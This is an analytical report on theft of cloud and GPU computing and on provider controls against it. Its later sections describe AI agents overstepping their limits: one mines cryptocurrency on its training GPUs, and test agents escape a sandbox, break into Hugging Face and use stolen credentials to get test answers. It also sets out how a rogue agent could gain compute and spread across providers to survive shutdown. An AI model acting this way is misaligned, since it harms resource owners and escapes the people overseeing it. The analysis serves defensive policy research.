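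Google went further in June 2024 and began disabling leaked service account keys by default. These keys, which programs use to control cloud resources, are different from the map keys that Google had told customers to publish.

A 2023 investigation by Unit 42 provides unusually direct evidence that restricting leaked keys works. Its researchers leaked AWS keys on GitHub to study a gang of miners. Amazon restricted the keys within two minutes, while the gang took about five minutes to start using them. The researchers had to remove the restriction to see what the gang would do next. But they also found signs that the gang was mining on hundreds of machines, so it must have been getting other usable credentials. Unit 42 suspected that it was finding exposed keys that Amazon had not detected.

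Providers also have to update a blocklist as thieves change targets. Amazon added its hosted AI models to the restrictions in 2024, after thieves had started using leaked keys to access them.

Restriction can't help with keys that never appear in public, such as those stolen by infostealers or by malware like the program planted in LiteLLM. But thieves still seem to search public code, since Google found a group collecting keys there in 2026.

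Deleting a key may not stop the thief at once, either. In ten trials reported by Enterprise DNA (2026), the security firm Aikido deleted Google API keys and kept sending requests with them. Some requests still worked up to 23 minutes later, because not all of Google's servers had registered the deletion. Bitdefender warns that a thief who sends enough requests can keep finding servers that still accept the key. Twenty-three minutes of misuse might cost a few hundred dollars at $200 every ten minutes, but could cost more than $20,000 at the rate Danan saw.

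### Detecting miners

Providers look for miners in several ways. Amazon's GuardDuty has checked for connections to known mining pools since 2017. In 2022, Google introduced a tool that scans a virtual machine's memory from outside the machine to find mining software, so malware inside can't simply switch it off. Both products cost extra, and customers have to enable them. The providers also monitor their own networks for abuse, but publish little about how.

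This monitoring catches some thefts. Amazon noticed the November 2025 campaign within about four days, and Microsoft warned USAID about its miners. But nobody has published the share of miners that these systems miss, and a provider can't easily count thefts it hasn't noticed.

Thieves have responded by making their miners harder to detect. Some limit how much of the processor they use or send their results through a proxy, and SANSAR feeds false GPU readings to monitoring tools. Google's memory scanner looks for the mining program itself, so it may still detect a miner that hides its GPU activity from software inside the machine. But a scanner built to recognise miners could miss a stolen machine running a language model.

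### Google's promise to cover mining losses

In June 2023, Google promised up to $1 million in credits to customers of its premium security service if its tools failed to detect a miner that ran up a bill on their virtual machines. To qualify, customers must follow Google's security instructions and report the theft promptly. The offer gives Google a direct financial reason to find miners.

Google's promise applies only to customers who pay for its premium service. Most of the victims in this record were not known to be paying for it, and a small business is unlikely to buy it. The promise also covers mining on virtual machines, not theft of AI models, so it wouldn't have helped Danan or the tyre shop. Google doesn't seem to have published how many customers have claimed or how much it has paid. Without those figures, we can't tell whether the promise reduced theft or mainly helped to sell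 the service.

### Who bears the loss

The standard terms put most of the risk on customers. Amazon's customer agreement makes them responsible for everything that happens under their account, whether or not they authorised it, unless Amazon caused the problem by breaking the agreement. Microsoft holds customers responsible for keeping their credentials safe. Google's customers owe any charges that build up before a spending cap takes effect, according to its documentation.

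Providers often forgive at least part of the bill, but they decide case by case. A refund also costs them less than its face value. Davies's $18,400 was the list price of AI usage that wasn't his, while Google's cost was the electricity and the value of whatever else the chips could have been used for. Waiving the charge cost Google little if the chips would otherwise have been idle, but much more if paying customers were waiting for them.

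With a fraudulent account, the provider has nobody else to bill. Amazon couldn't collect from Ho once charges to Merrill's cards stopped going through, and Parks left two providers with millions in unpaid charges. This difference in who bears the loss fits the order in which controls appeared. Providers were asking for payment cards, restricting GPUs and closing free plans, all of which mainly protect the provider, years before Google offered a hard spending cap, which mainly protects the customer.

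Providers do seem to care about account takeovers. They have spent heavily on detection, and Microsoft went to court over Storm-2139. Customers who fear an unlimited bill may also choose a competitor. But the terms let providers treat a slow alert as the customer's problem, and Google made its main changes to its keys and caps after outsiders had publicised the losses. If a rule had made providers pay for any use beyond a customer's chosen budget, they would probably have introduced a working cap much sooner, though there would also have been more outages and perhaps higher prices.

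### Identity checks on cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. The department doesn't appear to have issued a final version. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind the rule, but the identity checks rested on an older one from 2021. The rule wouldn't prevent account takeovers, because the real customer has already passed the check. It might not have stopped the two largest frauds either, because Parks was American and Ho, who was in Singapore, had an American's documents.

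## How much computing the thefts amount to

Hash rates, bills and device counts can all be converted into H100-equivalents, but each conversion needs at least one guess about the hardware. The conversions use an H100 speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

### Mining malware

A simple formula gives the number of hijacked processors mining Monero:

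processors = illicit share × network hash rate ÷ hash rate per processor

The Monero network's hash rate was 4.91 billion hashes per second on 25 July 2026, according to Kryptex's *XMR mining pool*. The only measurement we have of the illicit share is from 2019, when Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil traced 4.37% of coins to thieves. We assume that the same share applies in 2026 and that each processor computes 10,000 hashes per second, which is roughly what a good recent desktop chip can do.

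Based on those inputs, thieves compute about 215 million hashes per second, which takes about 21,500 processors. If each processor performs a trillion 8-bit operations per second, together they perform about as many as 11 H100s.

The estimated number of processors could easily be wrong by several times, but the estimate in H100-equivalents is somewhat more reliable. An old office computer makes fewer hashes than a new one and also performs fewer operations, so the two errors partly cancel. The H100 estimate depends more on a guess about how many operations a processor could perform in the time it takes to make one hash. Some server chips have special instructions for AI and might manage ten times as many. With that assumption, and the higher network rate of 6.52 billion that CoinWarz's *Monero Hashrate Chart* showed on 18 May 2026, the estimate rises to about 140 H100-equivalents. With the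 July rate, the original processor and an illicit share of only 1%, it falls to 2.5.

The thieves' share could well be lower. WhatToMine's *Monero (XMR)* lists a special-purpose machine, Bitmain's Antminer X5, that makes 212,000 hashes per second, the same rate as 21 of the assumed processors. Each X5 that an honest miner buys shrinks the thieves' share. But the exact share doesn't matter much, because even if thieves had run the entire Monero network in July, its roughly 490,000 processors would have equalled only about 250 H100s.

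### Televisions, routers and cameras

The estimate for household botnets depends on a guess about the speed of a cheap chip. If a television box performs 100 billion operations per second, a tenth as many as the desktop processor, Kimwolf's two million devices would equal about 100 H100s. A million devices at half that speed would equal 25, and the 10 million that Google reported for BADBOX 2.0 would equal about 500. Nobody seems to have used these botnets for serious computing, so these figures describe the operators' theoretical capacity.

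### Rented machines

For a cloud account, dividing the bill by the hourly price of a GPU gives the number of GPU-hours. Two large buyers' spending gives an idea of the price. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. Ignoring the second site, that is at most $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents over that year. If its capacity averaged the midpoint of those two figures, OpenAI paid about $1.70 per H100-equivalent per hour.

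For bulk buyers, $3 an hour per H100 is a reasonable middle figure, but customers without a contract often pay much more. The AWS machine that Oligo Security priced at $98 an hour in 2024 appears to be the type with eight H100s, or about $12 an hour for each one.

USAID's bill of about $500,000 would therefore pay for 41,000 to 167,000 H100-hours. Nobody has published how long the thief had the accounts, but the bill would cover 57 to 230 H100s running continuously for a month, or 1,700 to 6,900 for a day. If the thief rented machines without GPUs, the amount of computing stolen was far lower.

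The two big frauds are older and used older chips. Ho used $3.21 million worth of computing in the 27 days before AWS suspended his main account in January 2018. At $3 per GPU per hour, that is about 1,650 GPUs running continuously. Nvidia's best data-centre chip then was the V100. Its peak of 125 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision is about a sixteenth of the H100's 8-bit peak, so Ho had the equivalent of at most about 100 H100s.

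The $3.5 million of computing that Parks took over eight months works out to an average of 200 GPUs. Those would equal 13 H100s if they were V100s, or 63 if they were A100s, which Nvidia rates at 624 trillion operations per second.

These conversions make the old frauds look small because chips have improved so much. A thief who ran up Ho's January bill today, at $3 per H100-hour, would get 1,650 actual H100s. The dollar figures are therefore a better guide than the H100-equivalents to what a similar fraud could yield now.

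### Break-ins to GPU clusters

The estimated rent of the largest cluster in ShadowRay 2.0 would cover about 85 to 150 A100s, or 27 to 48 H100-equivalents.

Oligo Security's estimate of almost a billion dollars for the first ShadowRay campaign implies a very different amount of computing. If the estimate means a year's rent at $3 per GPU-hour, it would cover 38,000 GPUs, or 12,000 H100-equivalents if they were all A100s. The estimate is probably too high, but it is the only published figure for the whole campaign.

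### Why a bill for tokens overstates the computing

The same division gives odd results for stolen access to hosted models. The use of METR's key was worth about $600,000 over three weeks. At $3 an hour, that would be 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 400 GPUs running day and night. The Mexican developers' $82,000, which Maruccia described, would be about 570 GPUs running for two days.

The method does not work for the largest bills. If Jet Night's supplier really ran up nearly $1 million in eight hours, the thief would have been using about 42,000 GPUs, or a seventh of Colossus 1, which is hard to believe for one stolen account.

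A token's price exceeds the cost of the computing behind it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides figures for estimating the difference for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, which means its developer has published the parameters for anyone to run. A rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips can generate about 400,000 output tokens per second with this model if each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi, or about $12 per million. At that price, a fully occupied rack would produce about $17,300 worth of tokens an hour.

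The rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI. At 8 bits it can perform about half as many, roughly the same as 180 H100s. At $3 an hour each, those GPUs cost about $550 an hour, so the price of the tokens is about 32 times the cost of the GPUs.

That ratio is probably too high for a real provider, because its racks are not always full and longer requests take more work. Kimi's ratio also may not hold for the closed models that thieves prefer. Claude Opus 4.7 costs about five times as much per token, but outsiders don't know how much computing it needs. Still, dividing by 32 gives a plausible lower bound. By that estimate, METR's thief used about 12 H100-equivalents, and the $1 million bill represents about 1,300 running for eight hours.

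A large burst of requests can also use little computing. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from May 2026, investigated by CrowdStrike, in which a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. If each had returned 1,000 tokens of Kimi's output, the requests would have kept about four racks, or 760 H100-equivalents, busy for those two minutes. The thief would have used only 25 H100-hours.

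### The thefts in common units

The table brings these estimates together. The confidence column refers to the conversion, not to whether the theft happened.

| Route | Held at one moment (H100-equivalents) | Time held | Total used (H100-hours) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining malware, all Monero, 2026 | 2.5 to 140 | unknown for a typical machine | 60 to 3,400 a day | low: old share, guessed processor |
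| Household botnets | 25 to 500, on paper | months or years for a botnet, unknown for a device | little, as operators sold bandwidth | low: guessed chip |
| Account takeover, USAID | 57 to 230 | unknown, a month assumed | 41,000 to 167,000 | low: unknown chips and time |
| Fraudulent accounts, Ho | up to 100 in January 2018 | under three months | up to 110,000 | medium: known bill, guessed chip |
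| Fraudulent accounts, Parks | 13 to 63 on average | eight months, over several accounts | 74,000 to 370,000 | medium: known bill, guessed chip |
| GPU cluster, largest in ShadowRay 2.0 | 27 to 48 | unknown | 650 to 1,150 a day | low: based on an estimated rent |
| GPU clusters, first ShadowRay campaign | up to 12,000 | about seven months for some | up to 61 million | very low: doubtful valuation |
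| Model access, METR | 12 to 400, never under the thief's control | three weeks | 6,300 to 200,000 | medium: known value, uncertain markup |

Adding the smallest figure for each route gives a total of about 140 H100-equivalents, and adding the largest gives about 13,000. Both totals combine thefts from different years as if they had happened at once. For some routes, such as account takeovers, one or two cases represent the whole route because nobody has counted the rest.

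The result depends mostly on the valuation of the first ShadowRay campaign, which supplies about 90% of the high total. Replacing it with the largest ShadowRay 2.0 cluster lowers the high total to about 1,400. The next most important inputs are the speed of a household device, the type of GPU behind a cloud bill and how long that bill took to build up. For stolen model access, the most important input is the markup on tokens. The illicit share of Monero gets much more attention but hardly affects the result.

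For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, and that around 16 million of them were running. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the largest data centres had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing, which implies a total of about 44 million. That total may be too high, because the 12 million seems to include sites still under construction. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year, which would take 20 million at the end of 2025 to about 48 million by late November 2026, so 45 million is a fair round number for now.

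The high total is 0.03% of the world's AI computing, and the low total is 0.0003%. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to the high total every 15 hours. Thefts would have to be more than 30 times the high total to reach 1% of the world's AI computing. Undetected thefts could account for some of that gap, but it would take a great many to close it. The stolen share will also fall unless theft grows as fast as the industry. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026).

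### What a thief could do with it

A tiny share of the world's computing may still be enough for a particular purpose. For example, a single server can run one copy of a leading open-weight model. Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index in May 2026, has a trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they fill 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for the working data of several hundred short conversations. Newer open models may need more.

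Memory matters more than speed here. Eight A100s with 80 gigabytes each could also hold the model, although together they perform only as many operations per second as 2.5 H100s. At $3 per GPU-hour, Parks's bill would have paid for about 25 of these eight-GPU machines. The thieves in the table who got large GPU machines could therefore have met this need if such a model had existed.

Running thousands of copies takes less hardware than one might expect, because many AI agents can share one set of parameters in memory. Suppose 5,000 agents each write 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed that Epoch AI assumes users will accept. Together they need 175,000 tokens per second. How many racks that takes depends on how much text each agent has to keep in view:

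| Input per request | Output per rack | Racks for 5,000 agents | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tokens | 125,000 tokens per second | 1.4 | about 250 |
| 128,000 tokens | 10,400 tokens per second | 17 | about 3,100 |

The output figures are Epoch AI's estimates for all of the newest Nvidia chips, divided by the 48,000 racks those chips would fill. Agents that write software often need the longer inputs. A theft on the scale of the USAID case could meet the smaller requirement, but only if it lasted less than a month or the GPUs were cheap. No single case in the table could meet the larger requirement except the first ShadowRay campaign, whose total is doubtful and covers hundreds of separate clusters.

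Training a frontier model takes far more computing power. The largest training run of known size is xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. If H100s ran at 40% of their peak speed, which would be a good rate, the run would take about 175 million H100-hours, or 73,000 H100s for 100 days. That is about 475 times the most that Parks could have used in eight months.

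Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the computing used for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. If that trend has continued, a frontier run in late 2026 would need roughly ten times as much computing as Grok 4 did, or some 700,000 H100s for 100 days. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records is about that size. The high total for all the thefts is less than a fiftieth of what such a run would need. The leading developers also use much of their computing for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that the top five each had between 0.6 million and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

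### Why scattered machines don't add up

All these comparisons overstate how useful the stolen computing power is, because they count an H100-equivalent spread over thousands of homes as if it were an H100. According to Epoch AI, even conversions between AI chips are most accurate for training, where the number of operations is usually the limit. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes a measure for running models that also counts memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

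The gap is far wider for hijacked desktops. If each desktop can spare 8 gigabytes of memory, running Kimi K2.6 would require 63 of them, each holding one slice of the model. The calculation for each token has to pass through all 63 in order. If each step between homes takes 50 milliseconds, a token takes just over three seconds and a 1,000-token answer about 52 minutes. A technique that guesses several tokens ahead might cut that to 17 minutes. At the minimum speed Epoch AI assumes, the same answer takes 29 seconds.

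The thief could work on many answers at the same time, so the total output might be respectable even though each answer was slow. But the chain stops whenever someone switches off one of the 63 computers. If each has a 1% chance of dropping out in a given hour, the chain has only a 53% chance of lasting the hour, so the thief would need spare machines with copies of every slice. Television boxes would be much worse, because each has a gigabyte or less of free memory and the model would need at least 500 of them.

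Training a model is harder still, because the machines have to keep combining their updates to it. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, a full update is a terabyte. A home connection sending 15 megabits per second, the average rate in Kimwolf's record attack, would need about six days to send one. Compressing the updates and sending them less often would help a lot, but even with a hundredfold reduction, each exchange would take about an hour and a half, and a large training run needs many thousands of updates.

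Stolen GPUs have a milder version of the same problem. The chips inside one server or cluster can work together at full speed, but ten stolen clusters in ten companies can't easily act as one large cluster. They can still run ten separate copies of a model if each cluster is big enough to hold it. For a thief who needs one large cluster, the size of the largest linked group matters more than the total.

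Small models avoid most of these difficulties. A model with 8 billion parameters fills about 4 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, so a hijacked desktop could run one without exchanging data with other machines. The 21,500 processors in the mining estimate could therefore run up to 21,500 copies of a weak model, but without fast links they could hardly run one copy of a strong model at a useful speed.

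## Whether the record carries over to AI agents and other determined adversaries

Almost all the thieves in the record were people who wanted money. Applying their record to a government, or to an AI agent acting without permission, takes an argument along these lines:

1. Criminals of ordinary skill regularly obtain computing without paying for it.
2. A determined adversary would be at least as capable as those criminals, and more persistent.
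3. Access controls have not closed the routes that the criminals use.
4. Therefore, access controls will not stop a determined adversary from obtaining computing on the same scale.

In the conclusion, "the same scale" means roughly a hundred to several thousand H100-equivalents, which is enough to run copies of a strong open-weight model but far too little to train a frontier model. The premises don't establish whether a determined adversary could take much more.

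### How well the premises hold up

Criminals regularly obtain computing power, but much of it is on desktops, routers and television boxes, which are almost useless for large AI models. The argument depends on criminals regularly obtaining linked GPUs, and there is less evidence of that. Intruders have been mining on open Ray clusters since at least early 2024. In the November 2025 campaign, thieves asked AWS for machines with eight linked A100s, though AWS doesn't report how many they got. Ho and Parks probably rented hundreds of GPUs, but they are only two people. These cases show that ordinary criminals can get linked GPUs, but not how often they do.

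None of this took exceptional skill. The Ray clusters had no login, and Ho was a patient, unemployed man with forged driving licences.

An AI agent is harder to compare with these criminals because its abilities vary so much by task. When a criminal moved his botnet in March 2026, an agent did about 90% of the troubleshooting. Much of what Ho and Parks did was write plausible messages to support staff, which language models do well. But an agent has no legal identity or bank account, so it would have to steal or buy them, or recruit someone who has them. If it runs on a hosted model, it also depends on a company that can cut it off. A government has none of these handicaps, because it has staff, money and front companies.

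Persistence may help attackers less than expected, because providers can learn from failed attempts. PurpleUrchin could discard its free accounts, but a thief with a dozen good stolen identities has to be more careful with each one. Ho got only $21 worth of computing when he went back to AWS under a new name.

The controls have not closed the routes, but they can still make them much harder to use. If Microsoft's 98.56% figure for multifactor authentication held for every account, a thief would need about 70 times as many leaked passwords to get into the same number of accounts. That would deter most miners, but someone with tens of thousands of leaked passwords and a program to test them might carry on.

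### Computing that AI agents have already used

AI agents have used computing power without permission in at least two known incidents, which are a more direct test than the behaviour of human thieves.

One involved ROME, an agent built by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to Alibaba's technical report, ROME diverted some of the GPUs assigned to its training and mined cryptocurrency on them, although nobody had asked it to. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected an outside intruder or a faulty setting, then matched the times of the alerts with records of the agent's activity.

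ROME didn't have to get past a login, because Alibaba had already given it access to the machines. It also took up an activity that security products can recognise.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also used computing at Modal Labs, a cloud company. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says that a customer had put an application online that let anyone run code without logging in. The agents ran their code in that customer's sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted programs. Modal adds that nobody breached its own platform and that a sandbox is open in this way only if the customer chooses to make it so.

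The weakness was therefore much the same as in the open Ray clusters. Neither Modal nor OpenAI appears to have published how much computing the agents used there, or what it cost the customer.

Nolan (2026) reports in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* that OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only looked at the other two. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters source who counted Modal among the four services, which is slightly puzzling because the application at Modal didn't require a credential.

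Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate real threats from routine alerts. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Nolan's account suggests that the agents started trying to get out around 9 July and that OpenAI's staff connected them to the intrusion only on the weekend of 18 July. Nobody seems to have reported that Modal or its customer noticed anything at the time.

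The agents were persistent. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, according to a summary by METR researcher Hjalmar Wijk. Hugging Face's log of the intrusion contains more than 17,000 events.

But the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and had no obvious need for more GPUs. Their models presumably kept running on OpenAI's hardware, so OpenAI could switch them off. Quartz reports that OpenAI has since deactivated the model involved. To keep running after a shutdown like that, an agent would need GPUs its developer didn't control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an experiment in which a self-spreading program ran its own language model on GPU machines it had compromised. The experiment shows that such a program is possible, but not how long it would last if the machines' owners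 were trying to remove it.

### How many accounts a large theft would need

A simple model shows what it would take to go beyond the scale of past thefts:

machines held = accounts gained per day × machines per account × days held

The number of stolen accounts a thief holds at any time is about the number gained each day multiplied by the number of days each one lasts. A thief who gains 50 accounts a day and keeps each for two days will hold about 100 accounts, or 800 GPUs if each account runs eight. Holding 100,000 GPUs this way would take 6,250 new accounts a day, or about 2.3 million a year.

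The table shows how the result changes with each input. The last column uses the price of $3 per GPU-hour.

| Accounts gained per day | GPUs per account | Time held | GPUs held at once | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 2 days | 800 | $57,600 |
| 50 | 8 | 1 hour | 17 | $1,200 |
| 1 | 8 | 100 days | 800 | $57,600 |
| 6,250 | 8 | 2 days | 100,000 | $7.2 million |
| 10 | 200 | 49 days | 98,000 | about $7.1 million |

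The last row uses the earlier estimates for Parks of about 200 GPUs at a time and seven weeks per account. To reach 98,000 GPUs, ten people as successful as Parks would each have to open a new account every day.

At its peak, PurpleUrchin's program could open 4,300 to 7,200 accounts a day, about the rate needed to get 100,000 GPUs from accounts that include them. But these were free accounts without GPUs, so opening more of them would not have provided any. A paid account with a default GPU quota of zero also provides none until the provider raises the quota.

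Other controls reduce other parts of the product:

| Control | What it mainly reduces |
|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication, identity checks and automatic restriction of leaked keys | accounts gained per day |
| GPU quotas | machines per account |
| Detection of unusual use, and suspension for unpaid bills | days held |
| Spending caps and prepayment | machines per account multiplied by days held |

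A spending cap limits the total GPU-hours an account can supply. If a $2,000 cap covered GPU rental at $3 an hour, it would allow about 667 GPU-hours, or eight GPUs for three and a half days. A thief could use more GPUs but would reach the cap sooner. Google's new caps don't yet cover ordinary virtual machines, so this example remains hypothetical for its GPU customers.

Because the model multiplies its inputs, a provider can cut the total tenfold by cutting any one of them tenfold. Two weaker controls can together achieve the same reduction, for example if one halves the number of accounts and the other cuts the time held to a fifth. Providers are also technically able to act on two of the inputs at once. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out that providers already measure each customer's use for billing and can restrict it or cut it off at any time.

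The inputs aren't independent, though. A thief who starts more machines on an account is likely to lose it sooner, because the owner or provider has more to notice. The supply of accounts is also limited. Only some customers have a GPU quota, and many victims will tighten their security, so the 6,250th account of the day would be much harder to get than the 50th.

Another assumption in the model is that a thief loses accounts one at a time. A provider that recognises a pattern across many accounts can close them together, and AWS spotted such a pattern in November 2025. At two days per account, a thief with 100,000 GPUs would have 12,500 accounts open at any moment and would struggle to keep them from resembling one another.

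### How profit and tolerance shape the record

Past thefts show what was worth stealing for people who wanted money. By Lang's ratio, a miner who runs up a $5,000 bill earns about $94. If getting the account takes more than $94 worth of effort, the miner will look for an easier victim. Someone who wants the computing power itself, and values it at the market price, would spend up to $5,000 to get the same account, and so would attack harder targets and keep going after more failures.

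They wouldn't necessarily get 53 times as much, since the harder accounts may be hard for good reasons. The gap is also much smaller for LLMjacking. At silver.inc's prices, a seller takes in about half the value of the stolen use, so criminals already have a strong incentive to take as much as they can. The record of stolen model access is therefore probably a better guide than the record of mining to what a determined adversary could get.

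The record also depends on how much theft providers tolerate. Thieves who held 800 GPUs for a year would cost providers or their customers about $21 million, at $3 per GPU-hour. Spread over several large companies, that would be a minor loss, and some of the chips might otherwise have been idle. Holding 100,000 GPUs would cost $2.6 billion a year, which no provider would treat as routine. Providers could respond by requiring all new customers to prepay, or by having staff approve every request for GPUs, even if that inconvenienced honest customers.

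This makes it unsafe to extrapolate from small thefts to large ones. A tenfold increase in theft would probably provoke a reaction that made the next tenfold increase much harder. But providers can be slow to react, as Google was with unrestricted Gemini keys. An adversary who needed computing for only a few weeks could be finished before the rules changed.

A patient adversary might avoid provoking any reaction. In the third row of the first table above, the thief gains one account a day but keeps each for 100 days, and still holds 800 GPUs. Some of the machines in the first ShadowRay campaign may have stayed compromised for about seven months. A thief who kept each machine that long would need only one new eight-GPU machine every two days to hold 800 GPUs. Thefts of this kind are also the least likely to appear in the record.

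Owners do have one advantage against a thief who runs AI on their machines, because a large model is harder to hide than a miner. How much that helps depends on how much spare capacity the owner has. A university department with sixteen GPUs would notice within a day if a thief took over eight, but a company with thousands that it doesn't use fully might not notice for months.

### Whether quick eviction would stop a running model

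Miners can tolerate losing machines often. A thief who needs ten minutes to start mining and loses the machine an hour after breaking in has still mined for 50 minutes. A large model is easier to disrupt, and how much easier depends on how many servers it needs.

Kimi K2.6 fits on one server with eight H100s, so a thief who loses that server loses only one copy. Larger models have to be split across several servers. In a 2024 forum discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that a future model might take up five terabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter, and so need eight to twelve such servers. He thought an ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte per second might be enough to link them. In the same thread, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted that rogue agents could get much computing power.

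Wijk worked through a similar example:

- The model has ten trillion parameters at one byte each, so it fills ten terabytes. Twenty servers with eight H100s each hold half a terabyte of it apiece.
- For each token, one server passes the next an intermediate result of about 32 kilobytes. A connection of one gigabyte per second can therefore carry at most about 30,000 tokens per second, which Wijk halved to 15,000 to be realistic.
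- The model uses only a quarter of its parameters for each token. With two operations per parameter, each server performs about 250 billion operations per token.
- At 15,000 tokens per second, that is 3.75 quadrillion operations per second, or about 20% to 25% of what the server can do.

The GPUs would be idle most of the time, but the model would still run. A total of 15,000 tokens per second would be enough for more than 400 agents at 35 tokens per second each, if there were enough memory for their conversations. Wijk called the result borderline and said he had reconstructed it hastily. The result also applies only to data-centre servers, since the home connections in Kimwolf's record attack were more than 500 times slower.

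Suppose each of the twenty servers belongs to a different stolen account, and accounts last two days on average. The thief would lose an account about every two and a half hours and need ten new ones a day. Copying half a terabyte to a replacement server at one gigabyte per second takes a little over eight minutes, so if another account were always ready, the model would be down only about 6% of the time.

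If accounts lasted only an hour, the thief would lose one every three minutes, well before the previous replacement had finished loading. Spare servers with copies of each part would help, but each spare would need an account too. Cutting the time held from two days to an hour could therefore stop this model almost completely, while a miner would lose a modest share of each machine's working time. A smaller model on a single server could still run for about 50 minutes of each hour.

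Parks could open another account after losing one, but an AI agent that runs only on stolen GPUs would stop running if it lost them all at once. It could not get new machines unless a copy survived elsewhere or a person restarted it. Such an agent would have good reason to spread itself over several providers, so that no single company could shut down every copy.

### Renting GPUs with stolen money

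An adversary could steal money and use it to rent GPUs instead of stealing computing directly. The provider would receive its payments on time, no customer would complain about a strange bill, and the account could last for months or years.

In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would rent 57,000 H100s for a year, more than four times the high-end total for all thefts of computing power. But the hackers would first have to launder the money, and few providers would rent out 57,000 GPUs without asking who the customer was.

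The 2024 discussion, which began with Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* (2024), was largely about whether anyone could prevent this. Segerie argued that an AI agent able to earn as much as its GPUs cost could pay for copies of itself. If each copy also earned more than it spent, the number of copies would grow exponentially, though he expected it to level off eventually.

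Ngo replied that crimes are hard to prevent but that stopping agents from paying for computing is relatively easy. He added that agents become easier to detect as they do more work. In a later reply to Segerie, he argued that agents using millions of dollars' worth of computing would in effect be large criminal organisations, which the authorities have many ways to find and suppress.

Greenblatt wasn't convinced that legitimate computing would be easy to lock down, because it would mean controlling who can buy or rent ordinary eight-GPU servers. Wijk said he could buy or rent GPUs from many sources with hardly any identity checks, and that agents could recruit people to buy chips or set up sham AI companies. If the agents operated as dozens or hundreds of separate groups, finding one wouldn't lead investigators to the rest. He saw no realistic way to keep capable agents from getting any GPUs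 at all in a world like that of 2024.

But Wijk thought the world could shut agents out of most of the GPU supply, and that their position would worsen as companies handled new GPUs with more care. He specifically disowned the idea that agents could obtain 5% or more of all GPUs. Today that would be about 2.25 million H100-equivalents, roughly 170 times the high total for the thefts.

The record supports Wijk on both points. Parks invented a company and got GPUs from two of the world's most careful providers, and botnet operators have repeatedly rebuilt after takedowns. Kimwolf seems to have resumed attacks within weeks of losing its servers. Ngo's objection is stronger at the scale he had in mind, although Ho and Parks each took millions of dollars' worth of computing before their arrests. The prospect of arrest may not deter a government or an AI agent.

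One commenter on Segerie's essay suggested that agents good at hacking might control more than 90% of the internet and have more computing power than the AI companies. That seems to confuse the number of devices with their computing power. If 10 million television boxes equal about 500 H100s, a billion would equal about 50,000, or 0.1% of the world's AI computing power, and they would still lack fast connections. To have more than the AI companies, the agents would have to get into the data centres that hold the AI chips, where a few companies control access.

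Cloud providers could check the identity of anyone renting a very large amount of computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes such checks for customers above a threshold, measured in total operations and set high enough to spare most developers. The proposal covers building frontier models but not running them. Someone renting a single eight-GPU server would fall far below the threshold, so an adversary who wanted to run many copies of an existing model could spread the rental across hundreds of small accounts at different providers. Splitting the rental would work much less well for training a frontier model, because few companies could supply enough linked GPUs, and they would know how much the customer was using.
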